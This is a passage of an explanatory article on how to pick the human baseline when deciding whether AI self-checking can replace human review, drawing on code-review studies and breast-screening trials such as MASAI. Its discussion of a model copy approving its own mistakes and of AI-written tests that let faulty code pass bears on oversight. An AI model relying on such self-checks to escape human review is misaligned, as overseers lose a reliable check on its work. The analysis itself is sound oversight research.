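# Choosing the right human baseline when judging whether AI self-checking suffices

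## AI self-checking and the idea of a human baseline

In AI self-checking, an AI model reviews work that it or another copy of it produced. For example, a coding agent (a language model set up to edit files and run commands by itself) writes a change to a program and then checks it for bugs. A model describes the findings on a chest X-ray, and a second copy compares the description with the image. A model sorts ten thousand customer complaints into categories and then reviews its own labels. People used to do this checking, and many still do, so whoever runs the process has to decide whether they can drop the human check.

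To decide whether AI self-checking suffices, evaluators usually compare how much faulty work the AI catches with how much people catch, and drop the human check if the AI does at least as well. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, with which an evaluator compares an AI. An AI can do better than one group of people and worse than another on the same material, so two evaluators can both report honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

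Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. This is a share of individual respondents, not of companies, and the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review. Most organisations still seem to keep a human check, as 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. That review may not always be thorough. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

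Public records give a much smaller number. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched events from January 2024 to April 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They identified 2.83 million pull requests (proposed changes that await approval) from AI agents and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. In most of those cases the same product had written and reviewed the change, though not necessarily with the same model, since one product can run on several. The two figures are compatible because the 47% includes organisations that use self-checking only occasionally, while the GitHub figure counts individual changes and misses any review that left no recognisable signature.

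### Forms of self-checking

Here, the author is the person or system that produced the work, and the checker is the person or system that reviews it. Forms of self-checking differ in how separate the two are.

The least separate form of self-checking is a follow-up question in the same conversation. For example, a model writes a function, and the user, or the software around the model, asks it to review the function. The model's input still contains the whole exchange, including the instructions, intermediate reasoning and compromises. Having the requirements at hand helps the review, but the arguments that led to a mistake are also there and could lead the model to miss it.

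*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a procedure in which a new session of the same model receives only the finished work and a standard prompt, without the conversation that produced the work. The prompt covers factual accuracy, internal consistency, fitness for the intended setting, possible misreadings and omissions. Song compares this to code review by a colleague who did not write the code. However, a colleague has had a different education, while the new session runs on the same trained model and has the same gaps in its knowledge. In a variant, the new session also receives the original request, because without it a checker may be unable to tell that a feature the customer asked for is missing.

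A different model, usually from another developer, comes next. Strictly speaking this is no longer self-checking, but it is the obvious alternative to it and vendors sell the two together. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates four kinds of independence that a checker can have:

- context independence, where the checker has no access to the conversation that produced the work;
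- temporal independence, where the checker makes a single pass with no memory of earlier reviews;
- structural independence, where the checker does not work under the author;
- model independence, where the checker is a different model.

A fresh session provides the first of these but not the last. Song points out that using a model from a different developer does not guarantee different training data or unrelated errors.

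Checks backed by tests or tools are the most independent of the author, because part of the verdict comes from something other than a model's reading of the work, such as whether the program runs or crashes. In practice, systems often combine these checks with the other forms. For example, GitHub describes a coding agent that reviews its own changes before it asks a person to look, and that also runs scanners for insecure code, leaked passwords and outside components with known flaws. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a paper on levels of verification for AI reasoning, concludes that agents with feedback from running code consistently do better than those without it. It adds that AI-written tests are themselves suspect, and cites a tool at Meta that filters its generated tests before accepting them. If a model misreads the requirement and then writes the test, the faulty program will pass. Tests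 of this kind are also mostly limited to software, since other work, such as an X-ray report, can't be run.

The form of self-checking affects the result. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models told working code from failing code better in a fresh context than in the conversation that produced the code. A score for AI self-checking therefore means little unless the reader knows which form the evaluator tested.

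### Measuring a checker

A checker can go wrong by passing faulty work or flagging sound work. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 items, 50 of which are faulty. It flags 40 of the faulty items and 95 of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the checker passes (10 out of 50, or 20%). The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags (95 out of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty (40 out of 135, or about 30%). Medical researchers report the same information as sensitivity, which is one minus the miss rate (80%), specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate (90%), and positive predictive value, which is another name for precision.

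The checker's precision is only 30%, despite a false-alarm rate of 10%, because sound items outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one, and even 10% of them outnumber the faulty items it catches. If 200 of the 1,000 items were faulty and both rates stayed the same, the checker would flag 160 faulty items and 80 sound ones, and precision would rise to 67% with no change in the checker's skill. Precision on one workload is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. Miss rates and false-alarm rates carry over better, but not perfectly. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reports on the accuracy of medical tests, stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the setting.

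Plain accuracy, the share of all items the checker gets right, is misleading here. The checker in the example gets 895 of 1,000 items right, or 89.5%, but one that passed every item without checking would get 95%.

Vendors report only some of these measures. GitHub sells an AI code reviewer, Copilot code review, in several tiers. According to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026), 75% of the middle tier's comments pointed to real issues, which is its precision, and GitHub estimated that this tier caught 61% of the issues present, a miss rate of 39%. Both figures are GitHub's own. The most expensive tier caught an estimated 67%, but with lower precision and at a median cost of $7.90 per review, compared with $1.18 for the middle tier. These figures don't include a false-alarm rate, which would be hard to calculate because a reviewer can comment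 on any line or on something absent, so nobody knows how many "sound items" to divide by. An evaluator who needs the rate can treat each whole change as one item, but then a change with three bugs counts the same as a change with one.

All of these measures require knowing which items are faulty. Evaluators therefore score every checker against a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the faults. A reference standard can contain errors, and Bossuyt and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for one that has none. Some references are poor. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI used to detect inflammation around the roots of teeth, mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against examination of the tissue under a microscope, meaning that it missed nearly three quarters of the disease. The same review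 notes that a study can meet every reporting guideline even if its reference is just another reading of the image under test.

A weak reference standard can penalise a good checker. Suppose an expert panel decided which of the 1,000 items were faulty and overlooked only 20 faults, all of them among the checker's 95 "false alarms". The checker's precision is then 44% rather than 30%, and its miss rate is 14% rather than 20%. A human baseline can hide the problem, because human reviewers are likely to overlook what a human panel overlooked, and the scoring then counts their misses as correct passes.

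### Three fields where people check work

Much of what researchers know about human checkers comes from work that has little to do with AI.

In code review, a developer proposes a change and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared program. Reviewers look for bugs and comment on design, style and missing tests. AI has moved into this field quickly. GitHub reports, in a guide to reviewing agents' pull requests, that more than one in five code reviews on its site involve an agent.

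Second reads are common in medical imaging, especially in breast cancer screening. In double reading, two readers judge the same image and follow a rule for settling disagreements, which is often to discuss the case or bring in a third reader. Some cancers that both readers miss are found in later years, which gives researchers a reference standard that does not depend on anyone's reading of the original image.

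Annotation means labelling text according to written instructions, for instance marking whether a post is abusive or a news story is about the economy. Several annotators often label the same text so researchers can measure how far they agree. For many labels, no later event will show which annotator was right.

### Why compare with people at all

AI self-checking should be judged against the human check it would replace, because no checker catches everything and a demand for perfection would rule out both. An organisation that drops its human check loses whatever that check caught, which can be less than people assume. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written pull requests, cites earlier research in which many such requests received no review. Automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing in the rest, and the people involved were often steering the agent rather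 than reading the code independently. An AI checker that misses 20% of errors could improve on that arrangement, but it could be disastrous in a hospital where two attentive radiologists read each image.

Few organisations could quantify how well their own human checks work. Only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track escaped defects (faults that reach the finished product), and 24% said theirs track no measure of code review at all. This is partly why evaluators use a published human baseline from elsewhere.

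Even a good human baseline only measures how well people do a task, which may not be how well the task needs to be done. If human reviewers miss half of all security holes, an AI that also misses half has matched them, but the product is still unsafe. The comparison can show that switching from human review to AI self-checking would make things no worse, but not whether the human standard was acceptable to begin with.

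### What decides the verdict

The result of comparing AI self-checking with a human baseline depends on which people supply the baseline, which errors count, and whether the author and checker fail on the same items.

Current practice varies greatly in which people serve as the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how near AI comes to general human ability, calls for a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same tasks, instructions and tools as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, instead recruited 24 people with research experience in the field of their task and paid them to read up for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Each choice suits its purpose, and either result could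 be reported as "human performance". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attributes part of the contradiction between published comparisons of AI and people to differences in the sample of people and the mix of tasks. Neither sample fits the decision about dropping a check very well, because the AI would take over from a typical reviewer, the kind of person who would actually get the job, working under ordinary conditions. If typical reviewers miss 30% of faults and specialists miss 10%, an AI that misses 20% passes against typical reviewers but fails against specialists.

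A single miss rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors the checker missed. Two checkers may each pass 10 of the 50 faulty items in the example. If one passes ten spelling mistakes in error messages and the other passes ten flaws that let strangers read customers' records, the second checker is worse. A fair comparison needs each checker's error profile, which breaks down its misses and false alarms by kind and severity of error.

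A particular risk of self-checking is that the author and checker have correlated failures, meaning that they fail on the same items more often than chance would produce. One clear cause, when both are copies of the same model, is that the false belief behind a mistake can also lead the checker to approve it. The relevant measure is therefore the conditional miss rate, which is the checker's miss rate on the errors that this particular author actually makes. Suppose that an AI misses 20% of the bugs in a test set written by people, while a typical reviewer misses 30%. This favours the AI, but if it misses 50% of the bugs that the coding agent itself writes and the reviewer still misses 30%, the reviewer is the better checker for that agent's code.

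## Identifying the human check that the AI would replace

The first step in judging AI self-checking is to write down what would happen to the work if there were no AI check. This should describe what people in the organisation actually do, which can differ from the written policy. For example, if a team's policy requires a colleague's approval, but the colleague clicks "approve" within a minute on anything that passes its tests, then the human baseline is that one-minute approval.

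Without the AI check, sometimes nobody would review the work, or someone would approve it without reading it, which developers call rubber-stamping. The author might re-read it, or one other person might review it. In the most thorough arrangement, called arbitration, two people review it separately and a third settles their disagreements.

An AI can be better than some of these checks and worse than others. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 changes to a program are faulty and the AI misses 20% of them, so 10 get through. Authors who re-read their own work miss 60%, and a single reviewer misses 30%. If two reviewers' misses are unrelated, both miss 9% of the faults (30% of 30%). If the arbitrator also wrongly dismisses 5% of the faults that at least one reviewer flagged, about 7 faulty changes get through.

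| Check that the AI would replace | Faulty changes that get through | The AI, which lets 10 through, is |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | better |
| Approval without reading | 50 | better |
| The author's re-reading | 30 | better |
| One reviewer | 15 | better |
| Two reviewers and an arbitrator | 7 | worse |

The thorough arrangement can also raise fewer false alarms. If the AI and each reviewer flag 10% of the 950 sound changes, the AI delays 95 of them, and so does a reviewer working alone. Two reviewers flag about 180 between them, but an arbitrator who dismisses four out of five of those flags leaves about 36 changes delayed.

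### One radiologist or two

In breast cancer screening, an AI has beaten one human baseline and fallen short of another. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, reviewed 12 studies for the UK National Screening Committee. Three of the studies, covering 79,910 women, compared 36 AI systems with radiologists' original decisions. Of these systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and the reviewers describe all 36 as less accurate than a consensus of two or more radiologists.

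The evidence behind those counts is narrower than it may seem. One competition on a single Swedish dataset supplied 31 of the 36 systems, and only two of the three studies included a consensus decision for comparison.

One of the other studies tested three commercial systems on images from 8,805 Swedish women. The researchers set each system to flag about as many healthy women as the first radiologist had. The best system caught 81.9% of the cancers, compared with 77.4% for the first radiologist, 80.1% for the second, and 85.0% for the two radiologists' consensus. The gap between the AI and the consensus could be chance (p = 0.11), but the AI also flagged 34 of every 1,000 healthy women, while the consensus flagged 15. An evaluator would have passed this system if the baseline were the first radiologist, but would have had good reason to reject it if the baseline were the consensus.

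In their 2021 review, Freeman and colleagues concluded that AI was not specific enough to replace double reading. They also found no prospective study, one that follows patients forward from screening, of AI's accuracy in real screening. Researchers have since run such studies, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's move from proof of concept to randomised trials within a decade. Researchers have also changed what they compare. Most of the systems in the 2021 review were tested against radiologists, whereas the best-known trial since then compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

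### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared two ways of reading mammograms at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. After they excluded 19 women, the AI arm had 53,043 and the control arm had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

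In the control arm, two radiologists read every examination, which was the region's normal practice. The second could see the first's decision, so the readings were not independent. Radiologists in either arm could take a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

In the AI arm of the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), a program called Transpara sorted examinations by giving each a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. The radiologists knew the score from the start but read each image without the marks before looking at it with them. They had instructions to recall the women with the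 highest 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The women did not know which arm they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which arm's images to read.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Not all interval cancers result from reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

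### How non-inferiority works

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. The AI arm involved much less work for radiologists, so it would be worth adopting even if it found no more cancers, as long as it was not appreciably worse. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because it can only detect a difference, and a small trial often fails to detect one even when the new procedure is much worse.

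In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance, which is how much worse the new procedure may be than the existing one. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. They call the new procedure non-inferior only if even the worst end of that interval lies within the margin.

MASAI's non-inferiority margin allowed the AI arm at most 20% more interval cancers than the control arm, a ratio of 1.20. Lång and colleagues explain that they set it by weighing interval cancers against the reading work that AI would save. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the control arm. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just below the 1.20 limit, so the AI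 arm was non-inferior.

The width of the interval depends almost entirely on the number of interval cancers. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.151

and e^(1.96 × 0.151) is about 1.35. Dividing 0.88 by 1.35 gives 0.65, and multiplying gives just over 1.18. With a tenth as many women and the same rates, the interval would have run from about 0.34 to 2.25. An ordinary test on that smaller trial would also have found no significant difference, but the data would have been compatible with more than twice as many interval cancers in the AI arm.

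The result also depended on the choice of margin, since the trial would have failed on the same data if the researchers had allowed only 15% more interval cancers. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 (p = 0.41). Lund University nevertheless announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

Sensitivity did improve, with screening catching 80.5% of cancers in the AI arm and 73.8% in the control arm (p = 0.031). Specificity was 98.5% in both. Most of the gain came from radiologists finding more cancers at screening (29% more, according to Lund University), rather than from the small drop in interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms.

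In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues counted 46,345 readings in the AI arm and 83,231 in the control arm, a 44% reduction in workload.

### What MASAI replaced

At least one radiologist read every examination in both arms, so MASAI did not test AI alone, let alone AI checking its own work. In the AI arm, about nine in ten examinations had no second radiologist. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", according to the cancer news site ecancer.

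The result therefore applies to clinics where AI could replace a second reading. If only one radiologist reads each image, AI would replace that single reading, and MASAI had no arm in which images went unread by a radiologist. The radiologists in the trial were also experienced. Twelve of the 16 read at least 5,000 examinations a year, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. ecancer adds that the trial used one type of mammography machine and one AI system in one country.

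MASAI also changed two things at once. In the AI arm, most examinations had one reading instead of two, and the radiologists were given risk scores and marks. Comparing the arms can't separate the effects of these changes. The benefit of the marks may have outweighed the loss of the second reading, or the second reading may have contributed little on low-risk images.

### Adding a reader or replacing one

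Researchers can separate these effects by having the AI independently read every image that two radiologists read, and working out what each combination of readers would have found. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in 2023 on a Swedish study that found that AI with one radiologist performed about as well as two radiologists, as did AI alone.

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) analysed results for 15,356 women at six sites in Germany. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The AI was again Transpara, in a version with the same algorithm as MASAI's. If either radiologist or the AI flagged an examination, the two radiologists and a programme director met to decide whether to recall the woman. The process found 115 cancers.

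| Readers | Cancers found | Cases sent to the meeting | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Adding the AI to two radiologists raised the number of cancers found from 105 to 115, a 9.5% increase. It also sent 861 more cases to the meeting and led to 149 more recalls, or about 86 more discussions and 15 more recalls for each extra cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many radiologists a clinic has to spare.

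If the AI had instead replaced one of the radiologists, it would have found the 10 cancers that both radiologists missed, but the process would have lost four or five that only the replaced radiologist would have caught. The net gain over two radiologists was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.3), and its size would have depended on whether the AI replaced the stronger or the weaker reader. Adding a reader can't reduce the number of cancers flagged, because every flag goes to the meeting, but replacing one can. So evidence that an AI helps when added to an existing check doesn't show that it can replace part of that check.

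In another example from the table, one AI is compared with two baselines. On its own, it found more cancers than the average radiologist but slightly fewer than two radiologists together.

The study has limits that matter for replacement. Lehnen and colleagues did not follow the women long enough to find interval cancers, so the 115 cancers exclude any that all three readers missed, and the true miss rates are higher than those in the table. The rows with one radiologist are calculated from averages, and a radiologist who knew that the other reader was a program might read differently. People also made the final decision in every row, even the one for AI alone, which assumes that radiologists met to discuss the 1,223 cases the AI flagged.

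### Code that nobody reviews

In breast screening, researchers know exactly which check an AI would replace, because the programme prescribes it. Software teams have much looser arrangements, and many have only part of the check or none at all.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). They found that 61% had no review, AI alone had reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total. The fair comparison is with human-written changes in the same projects, and it shows little difference. In projects that had both kinds, 29% of the AI-written changes and 35% of the human-written ones had no review, and people took part in reviewing about 30% of each.

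Other researchers report far more human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged changes, meaning those accepted into the program. About 14% of human-written changes had no human review. For agent-written changes, the share was over 50% in mid-2025 but had fallen close to that of human-written changes by early 2026. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged changes written by a person and an AI together had no review or comment from anyone else.

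These figures differ partly because the researchers chose different projects and partly because they counted different things. Duma and colleagues, for instance, used a sample of human-written changes selected to resemble the AI-written ones. The figures also depend on how a study counts a developer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, this developer was the only person to examine 40% of agent-written changes. Independent review looks more common for agents' changes than for people's if the developer is counted as a reviewer, and less common if the developer is counted as the author. For decisions about self-checking, this kind of approval is closest to an author's re-reading, although the developer may never have read the code before. An organisation can't take its baseline from any of these studies, but it can count its own reviews in the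 same way, and should state whom it counts as a reviewer.

Missing reviews belong in the baseline. If people review a share *c* of the changes and miss a share *m* of the faults in them, the process as a whole misses

1 − *c*(1 − *m*)

of all faults. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, provide realistic values for *c*. They studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. By that definition, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For accounts that submit changes in bulk with automation tools, the share fell below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout the period.

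Suppose reviewers miss 30% of the faults in what they read. The human process then misses 44% of all faults at 80% coverage and 79% at 30% coverage. An AI that reads everything and misses half of the faults would be slightly worse than the human process for ordinary changes and much better for the bulk accounts. An organisation could therefore be right to drop the human check for some of its code and keep it for the rest.

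The formula assumes that faults are as common in the changes reviewers skip as in those they read. If reviewers skip mostly harmless changes, such as spelling corrections, the human process is better than the formula suggests.

### What AI has done to reviewers' workload

Many reviews that do take place are shallow, and there are signs that AI-written code has made this worse. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and surveyed 2,590 people there in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Forty-seven percent said this had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, and 19% said it had become less common. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

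AI review does not seem to have relieved the pressure. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for reviewing, but those who used or encountered it more did not find it easier to keep up with the volume, and those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty. Newman and colleagues suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review, rather than AI review causing the difficulty, but a survey taken at one time can't show which explanation is right. Most respondents still liked the results, with 78% saying that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% saying that it had made them faster. These are impressions rather than measured miss rates, and 54% also said that the AI's comments missed something important at least half the time.

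Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain in public records. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level on changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% on changes with detected AI use. The drop may be partly because AI tools had already removed the small mistakes people used to comment on, but reviewers with nearly three times as much code to read have probably also become less attentive.

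A 2023 measurement of human reviewers would therefore overstate the check an organisation would give up now. The baseline should describe the reviewers as they will be during the period the decision covers, with the workload they will have then.

Studies of AI as the only reviewer are a reason not to assume that AI would do better than the human check. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 pull requests and finds that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI and 68% of those reviewed only by people. Among 98 AI-reviewed requests that developers closed without merging, 60% had reviews in which at most 30% of the comments were useful. However, merge rates are weak evidence about missed faults, because a good reviewer rejects some changes, and a project that leaves a request to an AI reviewer may have had little interest in it anyway.

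### Is matching a poor check enough?

If people review only 30% of a team's bulk changes, an AI can do better than they do without being good. People disagree about whether doing better is enough. Some would apply a relative standard, under which the AI must be at least as good as the check it replaces. Others want an absolute standard, a minimum that any check must meet however badly people do the job now.

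The argument for a relative standard is that rejecting the AI leaves the current check in place. In the bulk accounts example, the AI misses 50% of faults and the human process misses 79%. An organisation that requires a miss rate of at most 10% would reject the AI and keep missing 79%. A minimum standard that applies only to AI can therefore let more faults through than no minimum. A relative standard is also easier to justify, since the organisation has already accepted the risk of its current check, while any particular minimum can be criticised as arbitrary.

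But the organisation may never have decided to accept that risk. Its review may have deteriorated because managers rewarded output. Under a relative standard, the worse human review gets, the easier the AI's test becomes. A company that wants to stop paying for human review could therefore neglect it for a year and then compare the AI with the weakened review.

Comparing each new checker only with the one it replaces can also lower the standard. Suppose an organisation accepts a new checker if it lets through at most 20% more faults than the previous one. After four replacements that each just meet this limit, the latest checker lets through 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as many faults as the original. The organisation can prevent this by comparing every new checker with the original human baseline.

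Growth in volume is also a problem for the relative standard, which compares rates, because the harm depends on the number of faults that get through. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 5% of them faulty, and its reviewers miss 30% of the faults. Then 15 faulty changes get through each month. If AI raises the team's output by 183%, the increase Bodkin and colleagues found, the team makes 2,830 changes a month, about 142 of them faulty. An AI checker that misses 25% of the faults is better than the reviewers but lets about 35 through. To keep the number at 15, the checker could miss no more than about 11%.

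How much this matters depends on how severe the faults are. If each one takes up an hour of a developer's time, 35 a month is a nuisance. If one in a hundred exposes customers' payment details, the team should expect a leak about every three months, and telling customers that human reviewers would have done worse is unlikely to help.

Bodkin and colleagues argue for a different kind of absolute minimum, based on what people understand rather than what they catch. They write about companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI, where a mistake in one system can carry over into the next. In their proposal, independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. Developers have traditionally learned what their colleagues have built by reviewing it, and an AI with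 a lower miss rate does not replace that. One developer Newman and colleagues interviewed gave this as a reason not to hand reviews over to an agent entirely. In the survey, however, people were almost evenly divided on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code.

Some organisations have fixed rules about human review that don't depend on how well people or AI perform the check. Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, which makes a free operating system, that require human review of every change. The company StrongDM instead instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Requiring human review guarantees little if the reviewer approves changes without properly checking them, and banning it can let through errors that a careful reviewer would have caught.

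The two standards can be used together, as they were in MASAI. Besides the 20% margin, Lång and colleagues required the AI arm to detect more than 3 cancers per 1,000 women at the interim analysis. It detected 6.1, against 5.1 in the control arm, and the trial continued. If both arms had detected too few cancers, the AI arm could have matched the control arm and still failed to meet the minimum.

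A team can use the relative standard to choose a checker and the absolute standard to decide whether the work is safe to release after that check. The absolute standard could be a maximum number of serious faults per month, so that it becomes stricter as volume grows, with trivial faults counting only in the relative comparison. If the AI beats the reviewers but neither meets the absolute standard, the team should use the AI but not take its better result as a reason to drop the reviewers. If the two together still let too many serious faults through, the team needs to add another check or release fewer changes.

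## Choosing between typical reviewers and experts

Once an organisation knows which check an AI would replace, it has to decide which reviewers to compare the AI with. Reviewers doing the same job can differ greatly in skill, so an AI may outperform the average reviewer on a team but not the best one.

The right baseline depends on the decision it will inform. If a company wants to know whether it can stop asking developers to review each other's code, the baseline should be typical reviewers. It doesn't matter how a security specialist would have done if no specialist would have seen those changes.

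An expert baseline is right when someone claims that an AI checks as well as an expert, because beating typical reviewers can't support that claim. It is also right when an expert would otherwise do the check, as when a hospital asks a senior radiologist to settle a disagreement. In text annotation, the equivalent choice is between crowd workers and trained coders.

Many organisations need both baselines. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. A security specialist reviews all changes to the payment code, including 5 of the faulty ones, and typical reviewers check the rest. The specialist misses 10% of faulty changes, the typical reviewers miss 30%, and the AI misses 20% everywhere.

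| Arrangement | Ordinary faults that get through | Payment faults that get through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check everything | 13.5 | 0.5 | 14 |
| The AI checks everything | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| The AI checks ordinary code, the specialist checks payment code | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Handing everything to the AI would reduce the total from 14 to 10. But it would also double the faults that get through in the payment code, where they could do the most damage. Keeping the specialist for that code avoids that increase and gives the lowest total.

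If experts are better than typical reviewers at the check in question, the choice of baseline matters only when the AI's performance falls between the two. An AI that beats the experts also beats typical reviewers, and one that does worse than typical reviewers also does worse than the experts.

### Replacing the first or the second radiologist

A Danish simulation shows how much can depend on whom the AI replaces. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) used 249,402 screening mammograms taken in the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. Two radiologists had read each mammogram without seeing each other's decisions, and an arbitrator had settled their disagreements. The women had 2,033 cancers, 558 of which were found only after the screening.

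The second readers were more experienced than the first readers and more accurate on every measure. The AI, a commercial system named Lunit INSIGHT MMG, scored each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers set it to flag examinations that scored above 80.99, because its specificity at that threshold matched the first readers' average. Using the same threshold, they then worked out what the programme would have found if the AI had replaced the first reader, and if it had replaced the second.

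| | Two radiologists | AI replaces the first reader | AI replaces the second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 6.03 | 6.09 | 5.91 |
| Change in sensitivity | – | none detected | −1.58 points |
| Change in the share of cases sent to arbitration | – | +0.99 points | +1.22 points |
| Change in human readings | – | −48.8% | −48.7% |

Replacing the first reader did not measurably reduce accuracy, but replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.58 percentage points, or roughly 30 of the 2,033 cancers. It also reduced the number of women recalled by 2.2%, or about 150. The two options saved almost the same amount of work, but replacing the first reader would have found about 45 more cancers than replacing the second.

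The likely explanation for why it mattered which reader the AI replaced is that the AI was about as accurate as the first readers at this threshold, as an earlier analysis of the same screening population had found, but less accurate than the second readers. An evaluator who compared the AI with "a radiologist" would have missed this difference. According to Elhakim and colleagues, no earlier simulation of this kind considered the readers' experience or examined the effect of replacing the other reader with AI.

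The study was a retrospective simulation, and its limitations could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers chose the threshold using the same mammograms on which they tested the AI, which can make an AI look more accurate than it would be on new images. On the other hand, women whom only the AI would have recalled were not actually recalled for follow-up tests. A cancer that the AI spotted and both radiologists missed therefore counted in the AI's favor only if it came to light by the next screening or within 24 months.

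The researchers also had to simulate some of the arbitration. When the AI disagreed with the remaining radiologist about a case on which the two radiologists had agreed, no arbitrator had made a decision, so the researchers assumed that arbitrators would be as accurate as they had been in real disagreements. In a working clinic, arbitrators might trust the AI too much or too little. The researchers tested for differences rather than for non-inferiority, so a small loss from replacing the first reader remains possible. The AI was also an older version (1.1.7.1), and a newer one might match the second readers.

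Even if the result holds, a clinic may not have enough of the more experienced radiologists to act on it, because replacing every first reader leaves all the human reading to them. Elhakim and colleagues warn that introducing AI could change who reads first and who reads second, so a clinic should consider the readers it would have afterwards as well as those it has now.

In the simulation, replacing one reader throughout was a worse option than letting the AI decide alone on the examinations with the lowest and highest scores and leaving the middle half to the two radiologists. The second approach raised sensitivity by 1.33 points and reduced human readings by 49.7%, but Danish guidelines did not allow a programme to replace both readers.

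### Finding the experts in code review

In the Danish programme, the more experienced readers were also the better ones. In code review, experience is a much less reliable guide.

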